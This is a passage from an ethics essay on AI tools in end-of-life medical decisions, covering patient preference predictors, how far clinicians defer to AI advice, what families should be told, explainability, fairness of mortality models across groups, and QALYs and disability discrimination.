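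Funer and Hempeler make a different objection, which would apply even to a predictor that was always right. They draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that an advance directive is more than evidence of what someone wants. The person who writes one is making a decision, much like someone signing a contract. A prediction is not a decision by the patient. Funer and Hempeler therefore rank wishes the patient expressed above inferred wishes, which are the only kind a predictor can provide.

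I find this a convincing reason to put a directive above a prediction, but it is no reason to put a relative's guess above a prediction, since the daughter's guess is not her father's decision either. Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, and claim only that a P4 could improve on current practice.

Mr A's own statements about nursing homes should count for more than any prediction of his wishes. He made them more than once, though perhaps without imagining that the alternative might be death. A predictor would be more useful if he had said nothing relevant.

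Funer and Hempeler want developers to put more effort into helping people write directives while they can. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style have suggested combining prediction with directives by having a P4 draft a directive that the person then corrects and approves. The prediction becomes the person's own choice if they read the draft carefully, but if they approve it without reading it, the signed directive is still a guess.

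### What if the patient would not have wanted a prediction?

People have preferences about their treatment and about how others should decide for them. Someone might want a ventilator and also want his wife to make the decision, even if she is likely to get it wrong.

Most people seem open to a predictor. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey by Wendler and colleagues in which 1,169 people imagined losing capacity after a car accident. Of these, 78.9% would want a predictor to be part of the decision, and 15.2% would not. A hospital that used one for every patient without asking would go against the wishes of about one person in seven.

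A patient who agrees to a predictor in principle also hasn't necessarily agreed to let a company or hospital read twenty years of private messages, many of which contain other people's secrets. Earp and colleagues would ideally get permission while the patient can still give it. Otherwise, they suggest asking a surrogate or using only public material. They point out that a P4 could run on a local computer without sending personal data elsewhere. This would reduce the risk of a leak, but the patient's consent would be just as necessary.

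Public posts may also be unreliable evidence, since people often use social media to present the life they want others to see. Earp and colleagues reply that people may also try to look good when they discuss future care with a doctor or relative. That is true, but a doctor can ask follow-up questions during the conversation.

The simplest remedy is to ask people in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2007 that an advance directive could let people choose between a surrogate and a predictor. But this doesn't help patients who never completed a directive, and they are the ones who most need a prediction.

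### Would it help relatives or push them aside?

Surrogates often find these decisions distressing, and some doubt for a long time afterwards whether they chose correctly. Supporters of predictors hope that a prediction of the patient's wishes would ease that burden. Mr A's daughter might find it easier to live with a decision to stop his ventilator if she had some independent evidence that he would have agreed. But she might find it unbearable to overrule the prediction and then watch him suffer.

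*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had acted as surrogates. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not have used one, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen. Interviewees commonly thought that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that predictors would be biased against minority groups.

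This is awkward for anyone who defends predictors on grounds of patient autonomy. If the surrogate is allowed to ignore the patient's wishes whenever she thinks something else is better for him, predicting them more accurately may change very little. If she must follow them, the predictor limits her authority, which many of these surrogates did not want.

Nobody yet knows whether a predictor would ease the burden on surrogates in practice, because the supporting evidence comes from people who only imagined having one. The case for using a predictor is clearest for patients with no relatives or close friends, because there is no family for it to displace and the alternative may be a decision by doctors who know nothing about the patient's values.

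### Are personalised predictors unhelpful or unnecessary?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if the patient's messages and records contain relevant statements about treatment, doctors and relatives should read those directly instead of using a P4. If there are no such statements, the P4 will still produce an answer, using patterns it learned from other people's writing. It may even write that answer in the patient's own style, leading a frightened relative to mistake a population average for the patient's own view.

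Fine-tuning also loses information, because a P4 trained on a patient's messages doesn't reliably preserve their context. If Mr A once wrote "just shoot me if I end up in a home", it matters whether he was joking, whom he was writing to and whether he wrote it last month or in 1998.

Marchegiani proposes a "patient preference retriever" instead. Software would convert each passage in the patient's records into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings would get similar numbers. A search for "living in a nursing home" could then find a message about "being stuck in one of those places". The retriever would show relatives the original statements with their dates and contexts, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The relatives and doctors would decide what the statements meant.

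Earp and colleagues published their defence a month before Marchegiani's paper, but it partly replies to it. They argue that a P4 should be compared with current practice, in which surrogates also rely on incomplete memories. A P4 could draw on far more material than any relative remembers, including messages from the last few weeks of the patient's life. It could also be valuable without being more accurate, if it were faster or helped patients with nobody to speak for them.

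The dilemma is less strict than Marchegiani suggests, because much of the evidence about a person falls between a clear statement and nothing at all. Mr A may have made hundreds of remarks about independence, pain, religion and his garden, none of which settles anything alone. A model might combine them better than his daughter, who may read her own preferences into them, as the survey respondents seem to have done.

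But whether it does is an empirical question, and Marchegiani is right that a fluent answer doesn't settle it. Researchers could compare a P4 with the same language model given only the patient's age, sex, education and diagnosis. If the P4 were no more accurate, the patient's messages would have added only style. Researchers would need to look most closely at people with unusual preferences, such as the minority who would want to be kept alive in a permanent coma. Starke and Jox warn that a fine-tuned model may fall back on the majority view in its original training data, and a test on typical patients could miss this.

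The two sides also disagree about Park and colleagues' study. Marchegiani points out that its researchers put the interviews into the prompt without fine-tuning the model, so the study provides little evidence about a P4. She adds that years of messages would not fit into a prompt. A system could get round that limit by retrieving the relevant messages and putting only those in the prompt. It could then show relatives both the prediction and the statements it was based on, which would keep most of what Marchegiani wants.

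Even then, the answer might depend on how someone phrased the question. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin notes that apparently irrelevant features of a prompt, such as politeness, can substantially change a model's output. Doctors could ask a P4 about Mr A's tracheostomy in twenty different ways and disregard the answer if it kept changing, though a consistent answer could still be wrong.

The question a predictor is trained on also has to match the decision. *Patient preference predictors revisited*, which uses neurological intensive care as its example, criticises existing proposals for neglecting timing, setting and relationships. Mr A might refuse to live on a ventilator but still accept one more week on it to see whether he improves. A predictor trained on answers about living on a ventilator would be little help in deciding whether to continue for that week.

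### Why are children a harder case?

Substituted judgment assumes that the patient once had values and could have applied them to the decision. Paula, the baby born at 23 weeks, never had such values, so a model has no past choice or settled preference to reconstruct. Her parents and doctors have to consider her best interests instead.

A model might try to predict what a child will want later. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) discusses a case based on that of Hannah Jones, a British girl who at 12 refused a heart transplant that doctors thought she needed to survive. She later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad. A correct prediction of this would have been a reason to encourage her to reconsider. But Wilkinson and colleagues argue that predicted future preferences cannot support substituted judgment in the way an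 adult's past preferences can. At most, they can help people judge a child's best interests, or help an adolescent think the decision through.

The treatment decision can also shape the preference the model is meant to predict. A child who survives with a disability may come to value that life because she has lived it. If a model considers only the futures in which the child lives, it can include the views of survivors who are grateful and of those who wish they had been allowed to die, but a child who dies after treatment is withdrawn will never have a later view to include.

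## Who decides once a tool has been consulted, and what must patients and families be told?

Mr A's doctors and daughter decide whether to stop his ventilator, and the hospital's model only gives them a number. But respect for autonomy requires that the patient, or someone speaking for him, actually controls the decision, and a number can weaken that control without anyone intending it.

Suppose the doctor opens the video call with Mr A's daughter by saying that the computer gives her father a 10% chance. She will probably ask whether the figure is right, whether it could rise, and whether other patients have beaten such odds. These sensible questions are all about survival, whereas her father worried about where he would live afterwards. If the doctor first asked the daughter what he had said about nursing homes, she would have his views in mind when she heard the figure.

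Doctors also face pressure to follow the number. In *When Medical AI Works Well* (2026), the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín points out that an AI recommendation often comes with the hospital's approval and impressive statistics. A doctor may have to justify rejecting it but not following it. If she follows it and the patient does badly, she can share the blame with the hospital and the vendor, but if she rejects it, she may look reckless.

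A low score may make doctors more likely to withdraw treatment, because they may have to justify overruling it. If Mr A's doctor overrules the score and he dies after three more weeks on the ventilator, someone may ask why she ignored the warning.

Developers also have some control, because they choose what the model predicts. Mr A's model counts everyone who leaves hospital alive as a success, whether they go home or to a nursing home. Nobody asked Mr A about that difference, which mattered a great deal to him.

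### Should a tool take the patient's values into account?

The ethicist Rosalind McDougall raised concerns about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments and coloured them green, amber or red. The ranking was based on disease-free survival, which in effect made living as long as possible the priority for every patient. A patient who preferred palliative care could say so only after the treatments had been ranked according to someone else's priorities. McDougall thinks the patient's own values should shape the ranking from the start, and calls for "value-flexible" tools that allow this.

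A tool that ranked Mr A's options by survival would put continued ventilation above comfort care, because ventilation gives him a 10% chance and comfort care gives him almost none. Using the same medical facts, a tool that ranked them by his chance of going home would rate them about equally, because he has almost no chance either way. Comfort care would then look better because it is less of a burden.

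Di Nucci (2019), in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replies that giving advice is different from making a decision, and that patients should take part in the decision but need not help produce the evidence for it. Di Nucci also thinks machine learning is well suited to handling the variety of patients' values, but worries that advice that included the patient's point of view might become opaque and no longer purely medical. McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, answers that these systems bring both risks and opportunities for shared decisions.

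Di Nucci's worry is justified for Mr A's 10%. An estimate of survival shouldn't change because the patient dislikes nursing homes, and if it did, his daughter couldn't tell how much of the figure was prognosis. But nobody can rank treatments without deciding what makes one better than another, so a ranking that leaves out the patient's values has to use someone else's. Developers could avoid both problems by separately reporting the chance of survival, the chance of going home and the likely time on a ventilator, and leaving the patient or surrogate to weigh them.

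Adding the patient's values as an input may not be enough. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (2026) describes a Dutch system that does this, but the system weights those values based on the choices of 36 intensive care doctors.

*Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) suggests measuring a tool's effect on autonomy by value-congruence, or how well the treatment fits what the patient cares about. The measure comes from research on decision aids, which help patients compare treatments. Researchers could ask surrogates what mattered most to each patient, then see whether decisions fit those priorities more often in units that use the tool. This would be more informative than counting conversations, which is what most of the trials of prognostic alerts did. But it would not show whether the doctor had consulted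 anyone, because a doctor who correctly guessed a patient's values would also get a perfect score.

### How readily do doctors follow AI advice?

Some experiments show very strong deference to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

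| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion isn't necessarily deferring to it, because some cases lead doctors and software to the same mistake. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that doctors who could see an incorrect AI diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When doctors could not see the incorrect diagnosis, they still gave it in 19 of 47 (40%). A difference of that size could be due to chance.

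Intensive care doctors did much better in a simulation by Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Each of 38 doctors assessed six patients with sepsis, represented by a mannequin, charts and a monitor, and chose doses of fluid and a blood pressure drug. They then saw an AI recommendation, which the researchers had invented. The doctors said they would stop the system from automatically giving the recommended dose in 83% of the unsafe cases, or 92% counting those in which they asked for a senior opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations.

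This is reassuring about dangerous doses, but less so about prognosis. The unsafe recommendations were extreme, and a doctor can see that a huge dose is wrong for the patient in front of her, but she can't tell whether a prognosis of 10% is mistaken just by looking at the number. The doctors also knew that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients, and they had chosen their own dose before seeing its advice. Both may have helped them resist the unsafe advice.

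Distrust alone may not stop clinicians from accepting incorrect AI recommendations. In the 2026 pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI.

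None of these experiments was about withdrawing treatment. The oncologists in the study by Parikh and colleagues changed their survival estimates after seeing an algorithm's but hardly changed what they recommended, so doctors who defer to an algorithm's estimate do not always change their decision. Still, Mr A's doctors could, with little effort, guard against undue deference by writing down their own estimate before they look at the model's. If the two differ widely, the doctors can investigate why, and they should tell the family about the difference.

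### What should doctors tell the family?

If a prediction affects whether doctors recommend letting someone die, the family needs to know about it in order to question it. This is true even though doctors do not usually mention every score and calculation they use, and a family in distress may not want the technical details. Matthew Hanna, a pathologist whom Kusterbeck (2025) interviewed for *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults*, says that patients should know when AI is influencing their care, particularly if it could affect plans for the end of life. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a 2026 study protocol, cites experiments in which patients reacted badly when nobody disclosed the use of AI.

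Families need the result in a form they can use. Parikh and colleagues showed some oncologists a survival estimate in months, and the share of accurate estimates rose by 27 percentage points. When the algorithm gave only a comparison between a patient's prognosis and that of the doctor's other patients, the share rose by 2 points, which could be chance. Since the comparison gave cancer specialists little help, Mr A's daughter can't be expected to learn much from "high risk". It would be clearer to tell her that the model predicts about ten of 100 patients like her father will leave hospital alive.

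Post, Badea and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking bad news in the era of artificial intelligence and algorithmic medicine*, argue that doctors should present a prediction as a probability, and arguably also say how uncertain that probability is, though they warn that even experts find these ideas hard. Beil, Proft and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care*, write that probabilities are meaningless for an individual, so a predicted mortality of 10% is objectively no different from one of 90%. This is hard to accept, because Mr A's daughter doesn't know whether he will live or die, and it is reasonable for her to accept more suffering on his behalf for a nine-in-ten chance of survival than for a one-in-ten chance.

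The doctor should also mention any limits that could change the decision. She might say, "A program that compares your father with past patients estimates his chance of leaving hospital alive at about one in ten. That may be too low, because some of those patients died after their treatment was stopped. We also can't learn from it whether he would want to live in a nursing home, so we'd like to ask you about that." If she doesn't know how the developers handled those patients' data, she should say so.

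For *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department* (2023), Petersson, Vincent and colleagues interviewed 18 managers, doctors and nurses linked to two Swedish emergency departments, where the local authority had developed a model to predict death within 30 days. Some thought the score should not go into the electronic record, because patients can read their records online. It would be cruel to let someone discover a prediction of their death that way. But if a score influences a decision and nobody records it, neither the family nor a later reviewer can challenge it. Doctors can solve most of this problem by talking to the patient or family before they record the score.

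### What if the patient does not want to know?

*Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, a 2026 survey, found that 77% of respondents would want to know about an AI prediction of future disease, while 10% were opposed. The question did not cover predictions of imminent death, which more people might prefer not to hear.

Doctors can respect a patient's autonomy without forcing information on them. Before giving a numerical prognosis, a doctor can ask how much the patient wants to know and whether they would prefer that she talk to someone else instead. But someone who agrees to a tracheostomy without knowing that it will probably fail has not made an informed choice. So the doctor should at least tell the patient that she has information about their chances that might change their mind, and let them decline to hear it.

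Relatives sometimes ask doctors to keep a poor prognosis from the patient. The patient's preference is the one that matters, and the relatives may be wrong about it. Post and colleagues accept that a patient might live out their last days happily unaware, but think the patient is more likely to grow sicker, bewildered and anxious, and lose trust in their doctor.

Mr A's daughter has less freedom to refuse to hear the prognosis, since she is deciding for someone else and needs at least a rough idea of his chances. If she can't bear percentages, the doctor can tell her that her father will very probably die even with treatment. If she can't bear to hear that either, another relative may have to take over as surrogate.

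### Does the model have to be explainable?

*AI ethics for the everyday intensivist* (Tan, Modra and Hensman, 2025) proposes adding a fifth principle, explicability, the ability to question and understand how a tool reached its recommendation. The paper argues that doctors cannot apply the other four principles without it. To judge whether a recommendation will benefit a patient, for example, a doctor has to know whether the training data included enough people like that patient, and whether the output fits the patient's values.

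Others hold that proven reliability matters more. Complex models may predict better while being harder to explain, and Tan and colleagues concede that patients may prefer the more accurate recommendation even if they can't see the basis for it. Most patients can't follow the mechanism behind ordinary medical advice either. Beil and colleagues add in their 2019 paper that human thinking is also opaque, and that intensive care doctors already use conventional risk scores as black boxes. In their view, the difference is that we can ask a person to justify a conclusion.

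Explanations have also disappointed in practice. Festor and colleagues gave the doctors in their study four kinds of explanation and tracked where they looked. The doctors looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, but paid no more attention to the explanations. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, explanations do not consistently reduce overreliance and can occasionally increase trust in wrong advice.

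Even if nobody can interpret a model, its developers can supply much of what Tan and colleagues want doctors to know, including whose records they used, what outcome the model predicts and how they handled cases where treatment was withdrawn. For a decision like Mr A's, those facts and a good test of the model at his own hospital are more useful than a list of the inputs that influenced his score.

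The list is still useful. If it shows that a low consciousness score reduced Mr A's estimate most, a doctor who knows that he is heavily sedated has a reason to distrust the estimate. A record of good average performance would not have given her that reason.

The doctor owes the family an explanation of the decision, whatever part the model played in it. Without understanding how the software works, she can tell them that Mr A is still getting worse after ten days of treatment, and that even if he survived, he would be living in a way he said he did not want. If the only reason she can give is the model's estimate of 10%, she isn't ready to recommend withdrawal.

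### What do clinicians and the public think?

The largest study of public opinion is by Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025), *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*. In eight experiments with 5,837 participants, they compared reactions to AI and human doctors, mostly in cases involving unconscious patients. They call withdrawal of treatment "passive euthanasia", a label that many doctors and courts would reject. People approved less of withdrawing life support when an AI made the decision than when a human doctor did. This was true even when the AI only recommended withdrawal.

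The difference disappeared when the decision was to continue life support. Participants generally preferred decisions to turn life support off, according to the University of Turku's summary, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less*, so they weren't simply against stopping. The difference also disappeared in cases of active euthanasia, which in this study included giving a lethal injection or removing a respirator at the patient's demand. Perhaps people mind an AI's involvement less when the patient has clearly made the choice. Laakasuo and colleagues found that doubts about the AI's competence and its ability to explain its decisions accounted for part of the difference, so better tools might reduce it.

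Clinicians are divided about such predictions, and individual interviews often included both hopes and fears. None of the Swedish staff had yet used the model. One compared a prediction of death to a death sentence, after which the hospital would not bother to do anything. Others hoped that a score would prompt doctors to relieve pain and anxiety, or give younger colleagues the confidence to raise the subject of dying. Some feared that relatives would suspect the hospital of trying to save money or find organ donors.

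*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 200 German anaesthetists and 200 internists, who were similarly wary of preference predictors. Asked to describe the risks in their own words, 146 mentioned dehumanisation, 55 overreliance and 46 wrong predictions. As benefits, 122 mentioned faster decisions and 88 greater objectivity. One doctor objected that a program would leave no room for irrational decisions, which are sometimes legitimate.

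*AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation* (Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues, 2022) reports more enthusiasm among staff at a university hospital. In interviews about deciding whether to attempt resuscitation if a patient's heart stops, the staff described time pressure, personal bias and not knowing what patients wanted, and many were open to AI support. Clinicians who see how badly these decisions can go may be readier to accept help.

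Patients want to know how AI is used and want a person in charge. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (2026) surveyed 21 members of hospital advisory councils, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 4.48 for telling all patients how AI is used, 3.33 for letting them opt out, and 1.38 for letting AI make treatment decisions alone. Nearly all were white and most had a degree, so other patients may feel differently about opting out. *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* (2024) reports interviews with 24 German and Dutch patients who had an implanted defibrillator or a heart condition that put them at risk. They worried about losing the "human touch" but thought AI could make up for some of doctors' limitations.

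### Who is responsible?

In the radiology survey, 71% of respondents thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9% disagreed. Post and colleagues quote a World Health Organization report which says that humans "should remain in full control" of medical decisions, and Hanna says that AI tools do not relieve clinicians of responsibility.

It is fair to hold Mr A's doctor responsible for knowing what the model predicts, for checking the figure against what she sees at the bedside and for her recommendation, but not for a flaw in the training data that the developers never disclosed. The hospital chose the tool and should have tested it on its own patients before using it.

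The doctor also needs real freedom to disagree with the tool. Benjamin Collins, a doctor at Vanderbilt University whom Kusterbeck interviewed, and his colleagues looked for hospital ethics consultations involving AI. They found none, so they wrote hypothetical cases. In one, a doctor disagrees with an AI tool that classes a patient as a high suicide risk and recommends holding them in hospital. Hospital policy leaves the decision to the doctor, but she worries about being sued if she overrules the tool. A hospital could ease that pressure by asking doctors for written reasons whenever they withdraw treatment, whether or not they agree with the tool.

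Post and colleagues note that Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing". If a doctor examines Mr A, talks to his daughter and treats the score as one piece of evidence, the decision does not rest solely on the software. If the doctor approves whatever the model recommends, her involvement seems to add little. Bioethics Today's *The 'Sarco Suicide Pod' and Beyond* reports that the EU's AI Act classes medical AI as high-risk.

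The United States has left more to the clinician. Collins said in 2025 that doctors might need informed consent to use AI in surgery or research, but could otherwise use a tool approved by the Food and Drug Administration without consent. An American family could therefore agree to withdraw treatment without learning that a model had influenced the doctor's advice.

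## Do the tools treat patients fairly, and may scarcity count?

Mr A's 10% might be a good estimate for the average patient in his unit but a poor one for a frail man of 70. Justice requires doctors to treat like cases alike, so it matters whether a model's errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. It also matters what the developers count as a good outcome, and whether doctors may stop Mr A's treatment because someone else needs his bed. These questions need separate answers, because a perfectly accurate model could still serve a policy that undervalues disabled people's lives, and a model could be biased even in a hospital with plenty of empty beds.

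### Do errors fall equally on different groups?

The older evidence concerns severity scores that intensive care units have used for years. In *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested three of these scores on 166,751 American patients. The scores mostly ranked patients about equally well in every ethnic group, but they overestimated deaths most for Black and Hispanic patients. For every 100 deaths that the APACHE IVa score predicted in each group, 67 Black, 73 Hispanic, 76 White and 77 Asian patients died. The differences were smaller among the sickest patients, who are the most likely candidates for withdrawal.

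Newer studies have found larger gaps by age. Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, tested the recently revised SOFA organ failure score on 64,015 admissions in Boston. The AUC was 0.85 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 0.72 for those aged 75 and over. Among patients with a score of 10, 19.3% of the youngest group died and 24.5% of the oldest. The score slightly underestimated deaths among women and overestimated them among men. It ranked risk less accurately among patients who did not speak English (AUC 0.73) than among those who did (0.77), but there was no significant difference between recorded ethnic groups.

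That last result leaves out the 14.3% of patients whose ethnicity was unknown. Of these patients, 14.1% died in intensive care, compared with 7.2% of all patients. Researchers who exclude incomplete records may therefore exclude many of the people at highest risk.

Other recent models have similar problems. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes a model that predicts death within 30 days. Its AUC was 0.95 for patients under 50 but 0.85 for those aged 80 and over. Its calibration was also off by about 2.4 percentage points for Black patients, so the researchers recommended correcting it before use. *Developing and validating an explainable digital mortality prediction tool* describes a model for extremely preterm infants that overestimated the risk of death for babies of Black mothers. For a baby like Paula, such an error could influence whether her parents ask doctors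 to stop treatment.

Even a well-made model can make unequal errors. In this invented example, a perfectly calibrated model estimates each patient's risk of death at either 80% or 20%, and doctors treat 80% as a prediction of death.

| | 100 younger patients | 100 older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given an 80% risk | 20, of whom 4 survive | 60, of whom 12 survive |
| Patients given a 20% risk | 80, of whom 64 survive | 40, of whom 32 survive |
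| Survivors wrongly predicted to die | 4 of 68 (6%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

An 80% risk means the same thing in both groups, but older survivors are more than four times as likely to have received that estimate, because more older patients are gravely ill. Doctors could equalise the 6% and 27% only by using different cut-offs for young and old or by making the estimates less accurate. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model generally can't have both calibration and equal error rates when groups die at different rates. Calibration matters more to Mr A's daughter, because she needs a 10% estimate to be accurate for people like her father.

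Al Noman and colleagues' own model shows the same pattern. It wrongly predicted death for about 31% of survivors with Medicare, which mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over, and 23% of those with Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Only 494 of the 4,400 test patients died, so at these rates most of the patients predicted to die survived.

The researchers tried several corrections. Reweighting the training data cut false positives almost to zero, but the model then identified only about 15% to 45% of the deaths in each ethnic group. Missing so many deaths would be a serious failing in a system that warns doctors when a patient is deteriorating, but it matters less in a tool that informs withdrawal, because doctors would keep treating the patients it missed. So a fairness audit has to start from what doctors will do with the prediction.

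Averages for large groups can also hide errors in smaller ones. After a different correction, the model identified 80.5% of deaths among Black patients. It identified 17 of 18 deaths among Black women with Medicare, but only 2 of 5 among Black women whose insurance was neither Medicare nor Medicaid. Five deaths are too few to establish a pattern, which makes groups this small hard to audit.

Fairness corrections can narrow a gap between groups partly by making predictions worse for the group that had more accurate ones. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) reports that a language model missed 30.6% of deaths among men and 22.3% among women. With the new prompting method, it missed 25.9% and 25.6%, so the gap almost disappeared, partly because the model missed more women's deaths. The age gap also shrank, but the model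 still missed 29.6% of deaths among patients aged 60 and over and 17.0% among younger adults.

### When one group's records are too pessimistic

A model can pass a calibration check in every group and still be unjust, because past withdrawals distort the records it learns from. Suppose patients in groups C and D all have a 12% chance of survival if treatment continues, but doctors had continued treating everyone in group C and stopped early for a third of group D, and those patients died.

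| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Past patients | 300 | 300 |
| Treatment continued | 300, of whom 36 survived | 200, of whom 24 survived |
| Treatment withdrawn early | 0 | 100, of whom none survived |
| Survival in the records | 12% | 8% |
| Decision if the threshold is 10% | Continue | Withdraw |

Researchers train a model on these records, and the hospital withdraws treatment from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Of the next 300 patients in each group, 36 survive in group C and none in group D. Both groups had the same chance of surviving with treatment, and the hospital applied the same threshold to both, but only the patients in group D lost their treatment.

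Comparing the model's estimates with the old records would not reveal the mistake, because 8% of group D did survive. Comparing error rates would raise suspicion, because the model put all 24 of group D's recorded survivors below the threshold and none of group C's. But the older patients in the previous example also had a higher error rate, and their estimates were right. To tell the two situations apart, an auditor has to find out whose treatment doctors withdrew. Among the group D patients whose treatment continued, 24 of 200 survived, which is the true rate of 12%.

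Removing group membership from the model doesn't fix this either. The pooled records contain 60 survivors among 600 patients, so everyone would get an estimate of 10%, which is still too low. The model might also reproduce the difference between the groups from age, insurance or postcode.

Doctors withdraw treatment at different rates from different racial and ethnic groups. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment and Hospice Referral* (Hennessey, Martin and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,121 Americans with severe brain injuries. Doctors withdrew or withheld life-sustaining treatment for 32.0% of White patients, 16.3% of Hispanic patients and 14.3% of Black patients. The White patients were much older, but after adjustment for age and injury, the odds for Black patients were still about half those for White patients. Half of these decisions came by the second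 day in hospital, although the American College of Surgeons recommends at least 72 hours of aggressive treatment. A model trained on these records might therefore be too pessimistic about White patients.

The difference in withdrawal rates may not be an injustice in itself. *Insurance Type and Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Therapy in Critically Injured Trauma Patients* also found less withdrawal among Asian, Black and Hispanic patients, and mentions religious and cultural beliefs, language barriers and distrust of doctors as possible reasons. If group D's families had asked doctors to stop treatment because the patients would have wanted that, those decisions would have respected the patients' autonomy. But the model would still give a later patient in group D who wants to continue an estimate lowered by other people's choices.

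Age is probably the most important case. A review of 81 studies, *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, repeatedly found that older age predicted withdrawal after severe brain injury more strongly than the severity of the injury did. Ellen and colleagues did not account for withdrawal, so some of the extra deaths they found among older patients may have followed decisions to stop treatment. If developers correct a score by raising every older patient's risk to match such records, the score could predict recorded deaths more accurately but be less fair to a man like Mr A.

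### Should age and disability change the value of survival?

Doctors can use age as evidence of how likely someone is to survive, or as a reason to value that person's survival less. An estimate that ignored age would often be wrong, and unfair to young patients whose chances are better than their organ scores suggest. Valuing survival less at 70 than at 30 is a moral choice that data can't settle. Developers can build that choice into a tool, as in the Dutch system based on doctors' choices, where age has its own weight.

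The argument for counting age in this second way is that a younger person usually has more years to gain and has had fewer already. Everyone who lives long enough is young and then old, so a rule favouring the young may treat people equally over a whole life, which a rule favouring one race cannot do. The main objection is that Mr A's remaining years are all he has, and he may care about them as much as a younger man cares about his. Such a rule would also penalise people whose life expectancy is short because of poverty or disability.

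Health economists often combine length and quality of life in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in worse health counts as less. In an example from Nielsen (2025), *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination*, a health service can afford only one of two life-prolonging treatments, each of which would treat ten people. Treatment A would go to nine people without a disability and one person with a disability, and treatment B would go to five people from each group. Either treatment gives people without a disability 20 more years and people with a disability 15 more years, but each of those 15 years counts as only 0.8.

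| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Years for people without a disability | 9 × 20 = 180 | 5 × 20 = 100 |
| Years for people with a disability | 1 × 15 = 15 | 5 × 15 = 75 |
| Total life years | 195 | 175 |
| Total QALYs | 180 + 12 = 192 | 100 + 60 = 160 |

Maximising QALYs favours treatment A because fewer of its recipients are disabled. Of the 32-QALY difference, 20 QALYs come from shorter lives and 12 from counting each year lived with a disability as worth less.

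Critics call this double jeopardy. *Refined utilitarianism in practice* explains the objection that disabled people, who already have a lower quality-of-life score, then get lower priority for treatment because of it. Frances Kamm, a philosopher whom Nielsen discusses, adds that someone whose only alternative is death may reasonably want a life scored at 0.5 as much as another person wants a life scored at 1.

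The case for QALYs is that money spent on one treatment is not available for another, so a health service that ignores how much good each treatment does will leave some people worse off than necessary. Health economists also rarely use QALYs to choose between individual patients. They usually compare treatments for the same condition using averages, and a treatment judged worth funding is available to disabled and non-disabled patients alike. A bedside tool that ranked patients by expected QALYs would not give disabled patients that protection.

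Nielsen thinks it is easier to justify counting a shorter life than a lower quality of life. The comparison seems right, because people can agree on how many years someone gained while disagreeing deeply about what those years were worth. But *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation* cites critics who reject counting either when the disability has nothing to do with the illness doctors are treating, as when a blind woman has pneumonia.

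One response is to value added life equally for everyone. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* gives the example of a treatment that raises the chance of surviving a period from 10% to 100%. If quality of life is 0.8 for someone without a prior disability and 0.4 for someone with one, the first person gains 0.72 QALYs and the second gains 0.36. Two of the measures that value added life equally give 0.90 for both. But in the extreme case, a measure that ignored quality completely would give a year of permanent unconsciousness the same value as a year at home.

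Mr A's own view of nursing homes can still count, but that is different from a hospital giving nursing home residents a score of 0.6 and stopping their treatment because the score is low.

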